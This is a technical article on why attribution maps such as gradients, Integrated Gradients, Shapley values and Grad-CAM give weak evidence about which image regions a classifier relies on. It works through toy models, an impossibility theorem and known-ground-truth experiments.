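# Interpreting attribution maps as evidence of what an image classifier relies on

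## Attribution maps and the four claims drawn from them

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or patch of an image, meant to show how much that part contributed to a classifier's output. Researchers also call it a saliency map or a heatmap. Software usually lays the scores over the image as colour, with brighter colours for higher scores. Early versions for neural networks date from around 2014, and the maps are still a common way to inspect image classifiers.

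People mostly look at the bright parts of an attribution map, but they also interpret the dark parts, usually as regions the classifier fails to use. This interpretation easily leads to proposals to add a component to the network, or a penalty to its training, that pushes it to use those regions.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, gives a clear example of this reading. Kumar trained very small networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The hardest pair was 4 and 9. For a 4 that the network classified correctly, the map was bright along the vertical stem and the horizontal crossbar. For a 4 that it misclassified as a 9, the crossbar was dim, and the map was bright on the upper stem and in the empty space next to it. Kumar calls this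 a "smoking gun" and says the network erred because it was effectively ignoring "the single most important feature that distinguishes a 4 from a 9".

The conclusion that a classifier relies on the region an attribution map highlights combines several claims, and the map supports only the weakest of them.

### From pixels to a map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class. Kumar's network is a very simple one. It feeds 784 pixel values (28 × 28) to 24 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or zero if it is negative. The network then combines these outputs into a single probability, which determines which of the two digits it predicts.

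Larger classifiers do more computation between input and output. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each location. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input and usually work on coarser grids, and the last layers turn the result into class scores. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and combines information across them using attention weights, which are numbers the network computes to scale how much each patch contributes to the others.

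A slight change in one pixel's value changes a classifier's score slightly. The ratio of the change in the score to the change in the pixel, as the pixel change shrinks towards zero, is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The derivatives for all the pixels make up the gradient, and a plot of their absolute values is the simplest attribution map. Kumar approximated this map by brute force, adding 0.01 to one pixel, running the network again, recording the absolute change in the output, and moving on to the next pixel. If the output went from 0.700 to 0.703, that pixel would get a value of 0.003 on the map. Such a map doesn't show whether the output rose or fell, or what happens when many pixels change at once.

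There are many other recipes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark, compares 13 of them. The main families are these:

- Gradient methods score each pixel by how sharply the class score responds to a small change in it.
- Path and Shapley methods start from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, and divide the difference between its score and the real image's score among the pixels.
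- Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, take the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weight them by their importance to the class, and sum them into a coarse heatmap.
- Occlusion methods replace part of the image with other content and record the change in the output.
- Attention methods use a transformer's attention weights, sometimes combined across layers, as in the "attention rollout" that *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes.

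Attribution methods can disagree about the same image and network. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog guarding a book, which VGG-16, a convolutional network, labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient map highlighted the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. A reader who assumes the network ignored dim regions would conclude from the Grad-CAM map that it ignored the dog, and from the gradient map that it did not. The chapter points out that there is no ground truth for explanations, so nobody can check which map is correct.

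### The four claims

Kumar's verdict on the crossbar, and most verdicts like it, runs together the following:

1. The map is low in this region.
2. The model's output does not depend on the region.
3. The region holds usable information that the model wastes.
4. The model ought to use the region.

Each can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Anyone can check that a map is low in a region by computing it, provided they specify the method, the class and any baseline. But Grad-CAM maps are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a low value is low only relative to the highest value in the same map. A region may also score low for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Feature salience* (2026), a controlled study of what drives attribution scores, found that low-level properties of the test image, such as high intensity or strong local contrast,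 dominated every attribution it tested, largely independently of what the model had learned. The study covers one combination of data, models and methods, but where its result holds, a region may score low simply because it lacks those properties.

To show that the output does not depend on a region, you have to change that region and run the model again. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also takes the view that testing what a model relies on requires perturbing the input. Kumar's map perturbs the input, but only one pixel at a time and by a hundredth of a unit, which is a much smaller change than removing a stroke. Kumar's two larger tests added random noise to the whole image and blanked out a 7-by-7 patch at a random position. With a patch missing, the 24-unit network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against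 misses) of 0.847, against 0.862 for a 64-unit network. These scores measure how well the networks cope with damage on average, not whether their output depends on the crossbar.

The missing experiment is to paint out the crossbar of the misread 4, record the output, and compare it with the output after painting out a similar amount of ink somewhere else. The comparison is needed because any edit disturbs a network a bit. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text together, includes such a control in its definition by taking the error after a misleading edit and subtracting the error after a matched edit that does not mislead. Without a test of this kind, we can't rule out the opposite explanation, that the network depended heavily on the crossbar and misread it as the bottom of a 9's loop.

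Whether a classifier wastes information depends on the data as well as the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates the information a feature carries alone from what it adds when the other features are available. Suppose the label Y equals X₁, and X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise. X₂ predicts Y well by itself but adds nothing once X₁ is known, so a model that ignores X₂ wastes nothing. A feature can also be useless alone but informative in combination. If Y is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match, neither flip alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. Neighbouring pixels in images tend to resemble each other, so a classifier can ignore a great deal without wasting information. Ewald and colleagues also show that an informative feature can have zero importance to a model, because the model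 may have failed to learn the association. Low reliance alone therefore doesn't show whether a model wastes information. Establishing waste requires evidence that including the region improves predictions, for instance from training classifiers with and without it and comparing their errors on new images, and evidence that the model in question misses that improvement.

There is some evidence about which parts of the image distinguish a 4 from a 9, and it fits poorly with Kumar's reading. A 9 also has a stroke at about the height of the 4's crossbar, where its loop closes. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) started with all 784 pixels of MNIST 4s and 9s and discarded those a network could do without, leaving about 114. These fell in four regions. The main ones were the upper middle, where the top of the digit is open or closed, and the lower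 middle, where some 9s have a hook. *ManiFeSt* (2022), which used a different technique, also lists the gap at the top of the 4 among the main differences.

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a trained convolutional network with 99.4% test accuracy. They searched for the smallest addition to an image that would change its label. For one 4, adding a horizontal line changed the label to 9, so the absence of that line was part of why the network had labeled the image a 4. Blank pixels can therefore carry evidence, and the "empty space" highlighted in Kumar's misread 4 may well include the gap that distinguishes a 4 from a 9. Kumar counts that space as an ambiguous feature that the network should not have used.

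The last question is whether the model ought to use the region. Measurements on the training images can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the classifier is for and on whether the link between region and label will hold where people deploy it. A hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray may be informative and easy to exploit, but no doctor wants a diagnosis to rest on it. If the anatomy around a tumour already reveals the label in one dataset, the tumour adds nothing to accuracy there. One could still insist that the classifier use the tumour, since the surrounding anatomy may not reveal the label in the next hospital's scans. Someone who only wants good scores on MNIST has no reason to care whether the network uses the crossbar or another stroke.

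### Reliance, underuse, faithfulness and localization

Four terms distinguish these questions. *Reliance* is how much the model's output changes when the content of a region changes in a stated way. The change must be stated because such measures quantify reliance under a particular intervention and are not general measures of statistical dependence, as *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, makes explicit. *Underuse* means that the model fails to use information in the region that would improve predictions even when the rest of the image is available. *Faithfulness* is whether the map's scores predict how the output changes under a specified intervention on the image. *Localization* is how much the map overlaps a region that people have marked, such as an object or a lesion.

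About 20% of the horse training images in PASCAL VOC, a well-known benchmark, carried a watermark, according to earlier work cited in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025). Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a score of 0.90 for a photo of a horse in a field with a photographer's watermark in the corner. Covering the watermark with grass lowers the score to 0.35, while covering the horse's legs lowers it only to 0.89. Judged by this kind of covering, the classifier relies on the watermark and hardly at all on the legs.

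A map that is bright on the watermark and dark on the legs is then faithful for these two regions, but it localizes poorly because annotators drew the box around the horse. A second map that is bright all over the animal localizes well but is unfaithful. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) warn of both mismatches in *SVD-Fusion CAM* and report finding faithful but poorly localized maps in their own experiments.

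The classifier is not underusing the legs if the head and body are enough to identify the animal as a horse. It could, however, be underusing the ears. Suppose it must also recognise mules, but keeps labelling them as horses and gives the same scores when someone edits the ears to be longer. If ear length is the only thing in the photographs that would correct those mistakes, the classifier underuses the ears. An attribution map of a single photograph cannot show this, because it takes many labelled photographs of horses and mules.

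### Why people want to know

One reason is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers reached up to 93% accuracy on background regions with no clinical content. Hinns and Martens looked for shortcuts in a dataset of human actions where, for example, climbers nearly always appear on rock walls. They trained one network on the biased images and another on a less biased mix, then averaged the attribution scores over named parts of the picture, such as "person" and "rock". Across three actions and two networks, the person was the most influential part in only one of the six cases.

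Averaging helps because single maps are unreliable here. Hinns and Martens note that a map may fail to reveal a shortcut in a given image even when the model consistently relies on it. A watermark that appears dim in one photograph's map is therefore poor evidence that the classifier ignores watermarks.

Others want to debug errors, as Kumar did. In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025), some cancers that a network confidently called normal showed no relevant Grad-CAM activation. This does not by itself establish that the network overlooked the tumour, or that making it attend to the tumour would fix the error. Some papers make a similar inference to explain why a modified network performs better. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) reports that precision rose from 0.8007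 to 0.8347 with an added attention module, and credits the gain to maps that follow the cracks more closely. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) contrasts a baseline's diffuse maps with its own model's tight focus on the lesion, and treats that focus as confirmation that the better accuracy is not a coincidence. In both papers, performance and the maps changed together, which could also happen if neither change caused the other.

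In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attribution as useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient alone when someone needs an explanation of the model's internal computation.

In medicine, a classifier can be accurate for reasons a doctor would reject. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to sort brain scans into three tumour types. On pituitary tumours it was right 94.87% of the time, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.13% of those cases, and only 3.21% of the map's total score lay there. Earlier work had shown that non-tumour cues in this dataset, including anatomy and the choice of slice, can predict the tumour type,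 so the network may be using a shortcut. Akter and colleagues don't conclude that it is, because their localization figures would look the same if the network relied on the tumour and Grad-CAM failed to show it.

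## How a region the model uses can receive a low score

Grad-CAM can give a low score to a tumour that the network relies on, even when the software has no bugs. Each common attribution method computes a particular quantity, and in some ordinary situations that quantity is tiny or zero for a region that the output depends on.

A toy model with two inputs shows most of these situations. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for how much of two image regions is visible, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and let the model's output be

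f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

A simple cat detector might have one input for each ear and output 1 if either ear is present. A photograph showing both ears gives the input (1, 1) and the output 1. The baseline shows neither ear, so its input is (0, 0) and the output is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show what several earlier methods miss.

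If someone paints out one ear, the output stays at 1. If they paint out both, it falls to 0. So the output relies on at least one ear being visible, but it doesn't matter which.

### The gradient

A gradient map gives region i the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, usually as an absolute value. At (1, 1) the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either input doesn't change the output and both scores are 0. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value, which also gives 0. Someone looking at this map would see two dark ears and conclude that the detector uses neither.

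There are two separate problems here. The first is saturation, meaning that the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows saturation on its own with a function of one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would reveal the dependence. The second problem is redundancy, which makes one-at-a-time occlusion fail too, because the remaining ear keeps the output at 1.

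Saturation also occurs in full-sized networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examined Inception V4, a convolutional network that correctly classifies over 80% of test photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. As an image faded in from black, the score for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so it was barely changing at the complete image, where gradient maps are computed.

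A feature can also score zero because the model's output is at a turning point. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) consider an anomaly detector that computes the logistic function of x², so its output rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = 0 the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 0, but moving x to 1 or −1 raises the output to about 0.73. They define a strong form of faithfulness in which a score of zero guarantees that small changes to the feature don't affect the output. No attribution method can satisfy this definition for their detector at x = 0, because a positive score would wrongly imply that the output rises with x, a negative score that it falls with x, and a zero that small changes in x have no effect.

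Potyka and colleagues nevertheless favour the gradient for smooth classifiers on continuous data, because a positive or negative derivative gives the true direction of change close to the input. This guarantee covers only non-zero scores, so it doesn't support conclusions drawn from the dark parts of a map, where the scores are zero.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the image x:

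IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

In practice, a program blends the two images in small steps, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property they call completeness.

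In the cat example, a blend with fraction α of the photograph has both inputs equal to α, so its output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each ear is 1 until the blend is half complete and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each ear's input differs from the baseline by 1, so each ear scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1.

Giving each ear a score of 0.5 is clearly better than giving both 0. Each 0.5 is a share of the total effect, and its size depends on how the method divides that total as well as on the model. It doesn't measure the effect of removing one ear, which is 0, or of removing both, which is 1.

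The method also needs a baseline, and the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores 0 however the network uses it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example in which Inception V4 recognised a killer whale with high confidence, but the map did not highlight the black parts of the animal. The article compares this to a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar of 0 would get no importance, even though it would be fatal.

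If the baseline has the same colour as one region, another region can also score 0. Suppose that x₁ in the toy model stands for a black patch whose blackness is the evidence. A black baseline leaves the patch in place, so the baseline is (1, 0) rather than (0, 0). The output there is already 1, the same as for the original image, so there is no difference to divide between the regions and both score 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output for the baseline is near zero, which would expose this case.

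The check does not help with a model that needs both regions, such as a detector that requires both the black and the white of the whale. An example is g(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). The baseline (1, 0) passes the check because the output there is 0. Integrated Gradients then gives the white region a score of 1 and the black region a score of 0, although repainting the black region would drop the output from 1 to 0.

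*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tried four alternatives to a single colour, and each has its own problem:

- The image farthest from the original in pixel values avoids any match, but it contains a lot of information about the original and hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, so an evenly shaded region can score low.
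- Uniform random noise will by chance match some of the pixels, and those score low.
- Gaussian noise around the original has the same trouble.

Averaging over many random baselines reduces accidental matches between the image and the baseline, but it requires choosing a distribution to sample from. A black image remains a standard baseline, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives it as the example of an uninformative one.

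That paper also describes one of the method's axioms, Sensitivity, too broadly, as ensuring that any feature the model depends on receives a non-zero score. The axiom in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper requires a non-zero score only when the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs. An image and a black baseline differ in thousands of pixels, so the axiom does not make a zero score good evidence that the model ignores a feature.

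An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the restriction matters. The function is again g = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the path from the baseline, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so small changes in x₂ never affect the output. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the full output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Yet setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

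Under another axiom, Dummy, a feature's score is zero if the function does not depend on that feature at all. People usually interpret a dark region by assuming the converse, that a score of zero means the model does not use the feature. This is false, because a feature the model uses can also score zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses Dummy in proving which sets of axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients, after other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

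### Shapley values and cancellation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed them, under the name SHAP, as a common measure of feature importance. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With p features and S a set of features already switched on, this is

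φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

The cat's ears can be added in two orders. In each order, the first ear raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each ear averages 0.5. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the second input added raises the output instead, and each input again averages 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between this answer and their own is "somewhat subjective".

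| | One region is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | Both are needed: min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Drop in output when x₁ alone goes to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when x₂ alone goes to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both go to 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, even though removing a single region is harmless in one and severely harmful in the other. None of the three methods reproduces these effects in both columns.

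Shapley scores can also be small because redundant regions share the credit. If any one of ten regions is enough to bring the output to 1, each scores 0.1. On a map with another region that scores 0.8, those ten would look like background, even though their combined score of 1 is higher.

A region's positive and negative effects can also cancel. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, 0.4 with only the first region present, 1 with only the second, and 0.6 with both. Adding the first region to the baseline raises the output by 0.4, but adding it after the second lowers the output from 1 to 0.6. Its Shapley value, the average of these two changes, is 0, even though removing it from the real image would raise the output by 0.4.

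Scores can also cancel when people prepare a map for display. A colour pixel has separate scores for red, green and blue, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* follows a common practice of adding the three before taking the absolute value. A pixel with +0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue then appears black. Averaging scores over a region can cancel them too. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary, but the average score over a whole lesion could be close to zero.

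Exact Shapley values also can't be computed in practice for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels and so 10,000! possible orders for switching them. Programs instead sample some of the orders or switch whole blocks of pixels at once. Many of the partly switched images are unlike anything in the training data, which may distort the scores further.

### Grad-CAM

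*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a calculation with three steps. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of the chosen layer, Z the number of cells in that map, and y the raw score for the class, before the network converts scores into probabilities.

1. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradient over the cells of each feature map to get one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
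3. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative values with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

Saturation can affect the first step. If the two ears are in two cells of a single feature map, each with value 1, and the later layers compute min(1, A₁ + A₂), both gradients are 0, so the weight is 0 and the map is blank. Using the raw score avoids saturation from converting scores into probabilities, but not saturation in layers between the feature maps and the score. Networks that only average the last feature maps and take a weighted sum have no such layers, so they don't have this problem.

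The averaging in the second step can alone erase a region, as Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a feature map has two cells with values 2 and 1, and the class score is the first minus the second, which is 1. The gradients are +1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the feature map adds nothing to the attribution map. But setting the first cell to 0 would lower the score from 1 to −1. HiResCAM keeps the difference in sign by multiplying the gradient and feature map cell by cell before adding.

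The ReLU in the third step hides evidence against the class, so a region that strongly lowers the class score looks the same as one that has no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted regions that raise the score, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and localized objects less well. The ReLU is a sensible choice for locating a cat in a picture, but a dog beside the cat can be dark on the "cat" map even if covering the dog would raise the cat score considerably.

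The map's coarse grid can also lead to a low score for a region the model uses. Selvaraju and colleagues give the grid's size as 14 × 14 for the last convolutional layers of VGG and AlexNet, two early convolutional networks. On a 224 × 224 image, that is one score for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. A lesion 6 pixels wide covers about a seventh of such a block and shares the block's score with everything else in it. Cells also match blocks only approximately, because each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is usually much larger than the block underneath. Evidence from the lesion may therefore appear as brightness next to it.

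Rescaling a map for display makes it harder to notice that a region the model uses has received a low score. Suppose a region has a raw value of 0.5 in two images. In the first image, 0.5 is the highest value, so the region appears at full brightness. In the second, another region reaches 5, so the first region is rescaled to 0.1 and looks dark. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* capped the scores in its Integrated Gradients maps at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels would not dominate the colours. A different cap would have changed which regions looked dark.

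### Blank maps from classifiers with one output

Many yes-or-no classifiers have a single output, z, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Standard Grad-CAM shows only what raises z, because its ReLU removes whatever lowers z. When the classifier answers "no", the removed part is the evidence for its answer, so the map can be blank even if the answer relied heavily on the image.

Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, fix this by taking the gradient of |z| instead of z, which flips the gradient's sign when the answer is "no". Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Attention IoU* and show that this is equivalent to giving the network separate "yes" and "no" outputs and mapping whichever is larger.

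Kumar's digit network also has a single output, but the problem does not affect its maps because Kumar recorded absolute changes. It could affect the mammography study in which maps showed no relevant activation for cancers that the network classified as normal. If that network had one output, for cancer, and the maps were computed from it without reversing the sign, we would expect blank maps for a "normal" answer.

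Some blank maps remain uninformative even after the sign is flipped. Zhang and colleagues applied the corrected method to a network that predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. For attributes where one answer was much more common in the training data, the maps for that answer were often empty or bright only in a corner of the image. For example, 38% of the training images showed "heavy makeup", so "no" was the more common answer. When the network answered "yes", 62% of the map's total score lay in the expected part of the face, compared with only 24% when it answered "no". They infer that for common answers the network relies mainly on its bias, a constant that it adds to z whatever the image contains.

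A classifier can rely on a region that its map leaves blank. Let z = 2m − 3, where m is the strength of the makeup the network has detected and −3 is the bias. For a face with m = 0.5, z is −2 and the answer is "no". The makeup region contributes slightly towards "yes", so its value on a map for "no" is negative. The ReLU sets that value to zero, which leaves the map blank. The "no" still depends on the region having little makeup, because applying enough to raise m to 3 would raise z to 3 and change the answer.

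Zhang and colleagues' error rates support this second interpretation for heavy makeup. The network missed only 11.3% of the faces labelled as having it and wrongly reported it on 4.6% of the others. A constant output could not separate the two groups, so the output depends on the image, including for most of the faces where the answer was "no". The maps may still show something real, since a second network, trained with extra weight on rare answers, put 59% of the score in the expected area for "no", compared with 24% for the first. But the maps do not show that the first network's "no" was independent of the face.

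### An impossibility theorem

Choosing an attribution method for its good mathematical properties may not prevent these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most popular properties do not help with a large class of questions.

The first property is completeness, generalized slightly to allow a distribution of baselines. The scores must add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. The second is linearity. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must be the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

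The theorem treats interpreting a map as a hypothesis test. Somebody wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to some distance δ from its value in the image. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays flat, and the alternative that it rises. The person sees only the attribution scores and then rejects the null hypothesis or does not, possibly with the help of a coin. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, taken for the worst model for which it is true. *Sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it, again for the worst model for which the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting its scores,

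specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the map and rejects at random half the time has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which reaches this limit.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must lie outside the small range of values in question, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

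The idea of the proof is that a model can be altered far from the image until its score takes any desired value, with no change to its behaviour nearby. Consider a single pixel with brightness 0.8, a black baseline at 0, and changes in brightness of up to 0.1. With only one feature, completeness means that the score must be f(0.8) − f(0). Here are three models that all output 0.7 for the actual image:

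- Model A outputs 0.7 at every brightness. Its score is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.
- Model B climbs steeply near the image, from 0.4 at brightness 0.7 to 1.0 at brightness 0.9. Below 0.7 its output follows a straight line back up to 0.7 at black. Its score is also 0.
- Model C is flat at 0.7 between brightness 0.7 and 0.9, and below that falls in a straight line to 0 at black. Its score is 0.7.

The pixel has the same score in A and B, but small changes to it have no effect on one model's output and a strong effect on the other's. A and C behave identically near the image, but the pixel scores 0 in one and 0.7 in the other. For models with many features, the proof builds the model as a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity then allows the same construction for each feature separately.

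Suppose a rule rejects "the output is flat" with probability r when the score is 0. The rule is then correct for model A with probability 1 − r and for model B with probability r. Specificity can't exceed 1 − r and sensitivity can't exceed r, so their sum can't exceed 1.

A score of zero therefore does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, though people have drawn that conclusion in settings where it matters. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

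### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the worst case, taking specificity and sensitivity as the lowest values over every model in a rich class, so a single pair of models can lower them. The proof gives infinitely many such pairs, but it does not show that training on photographs produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the data or the learning algorithm might add structure that makes the scores more informative in practice.

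They offer two kinds of evidence that this does not fix the methods. The first averages over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the true direction of change in more than a quarter of these models.

The second is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points. The image networks averaged 99%, 90% and 80% accuracy, respectively. They took 20 test examples and, for images, a sample of 10 pixels. To measure each feature's true effect, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values within 10% of its range on either side and recorded the output.

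One task was to determine whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and the other was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for turning scores into answers and plotted true positives against false positives.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline that set each feature to its minimum generally worked better than one that set it to zero, but both were often near chance, and nothing indicated in advance which to choose. On some of the tabular tasks, three simpler methods did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for perturbed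 copies. On images, all of the methods were near chance.

The image result is weaker evidence against attribution maps than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel. Moving one pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects most classifiers, so the task amounted to ranking very small effects. The total score over several hundred pixels may be useful for predicting the effect of removing a tumour or a crossbar, even if the score for one pixel is almost uninformative. SHAP was at a particular disadvantage because the program estimated its image scores by blocking out groups of pixels, while the test concerned pixels one at a time. The theorem has a version for groups of features, so the worst case extends to regions, but the experiments do not show how typical trained networks behave at that scale.

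The theorem also does not apply to Grad-CAM, whose rescaled maps are not complete because they do not add up to a difference in outputs. Nor does it cover how the output changes when a region is reset to its baseline value. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each score from a complete and linear method equals the drop in output from resetting that feature. This equality can fail when features interact, as it did for Integrated Gradients on min(x₁, x₂).

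The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients either, in their case because they don't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that wherever the gradient exists, it perfectly separates models that are nearly flat from models that are clearly not, provided flatness is measured over a small enough distance. But that distance may have to be very small. In the image experiments, the gradient performed near chance for changes of 10% of a pixel's range, and results were similar for changes from 50% down to 1%. Below 1%, rounding in the computer's arithmetic sometimes left the output unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which also works for larger changes.

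## Experiments where the answer is known in advance

Attribution maps of ordinary trained classifiers have no ground truth to check them against. Researchers can create one by building a network that cannot use part of the image, or by planting a feature in the training images and checking whether the network learns to use it. They then compare the map with what they know about the network.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

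In VGG16, the last feature maps feed into dense layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the cells in the maps. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an altered version whose last feature maps are grids of 14 × 14 cells. They set the weights on the bottom nine rows to zero and held them there throughout training, so the class scores can depend only on the top five rows.

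The cells in those five rows have large receptive fields, so they also depend on pixels well below the part of the image that the rows cover. Working back through the layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculated that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. They call this strip the dead zone. The network still classified reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

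They then made 200 test images with one animal in the dead zone and another of the same class above it. Half were composites of two ImageNet photographs, and half came from an image generator. For each map they calculated

μ = √(sum of squared scores in the dead zone) ÷ √(sum of squared scores in the whole map).

A map that left the dead zone dark would have a μ of 0. On the composites, the average μ was 22.7% for Grad-CAM, 51.7% for EigenCAM, and between 19.9% and 32.7% for five other related methods. Results on the generated images were similar.

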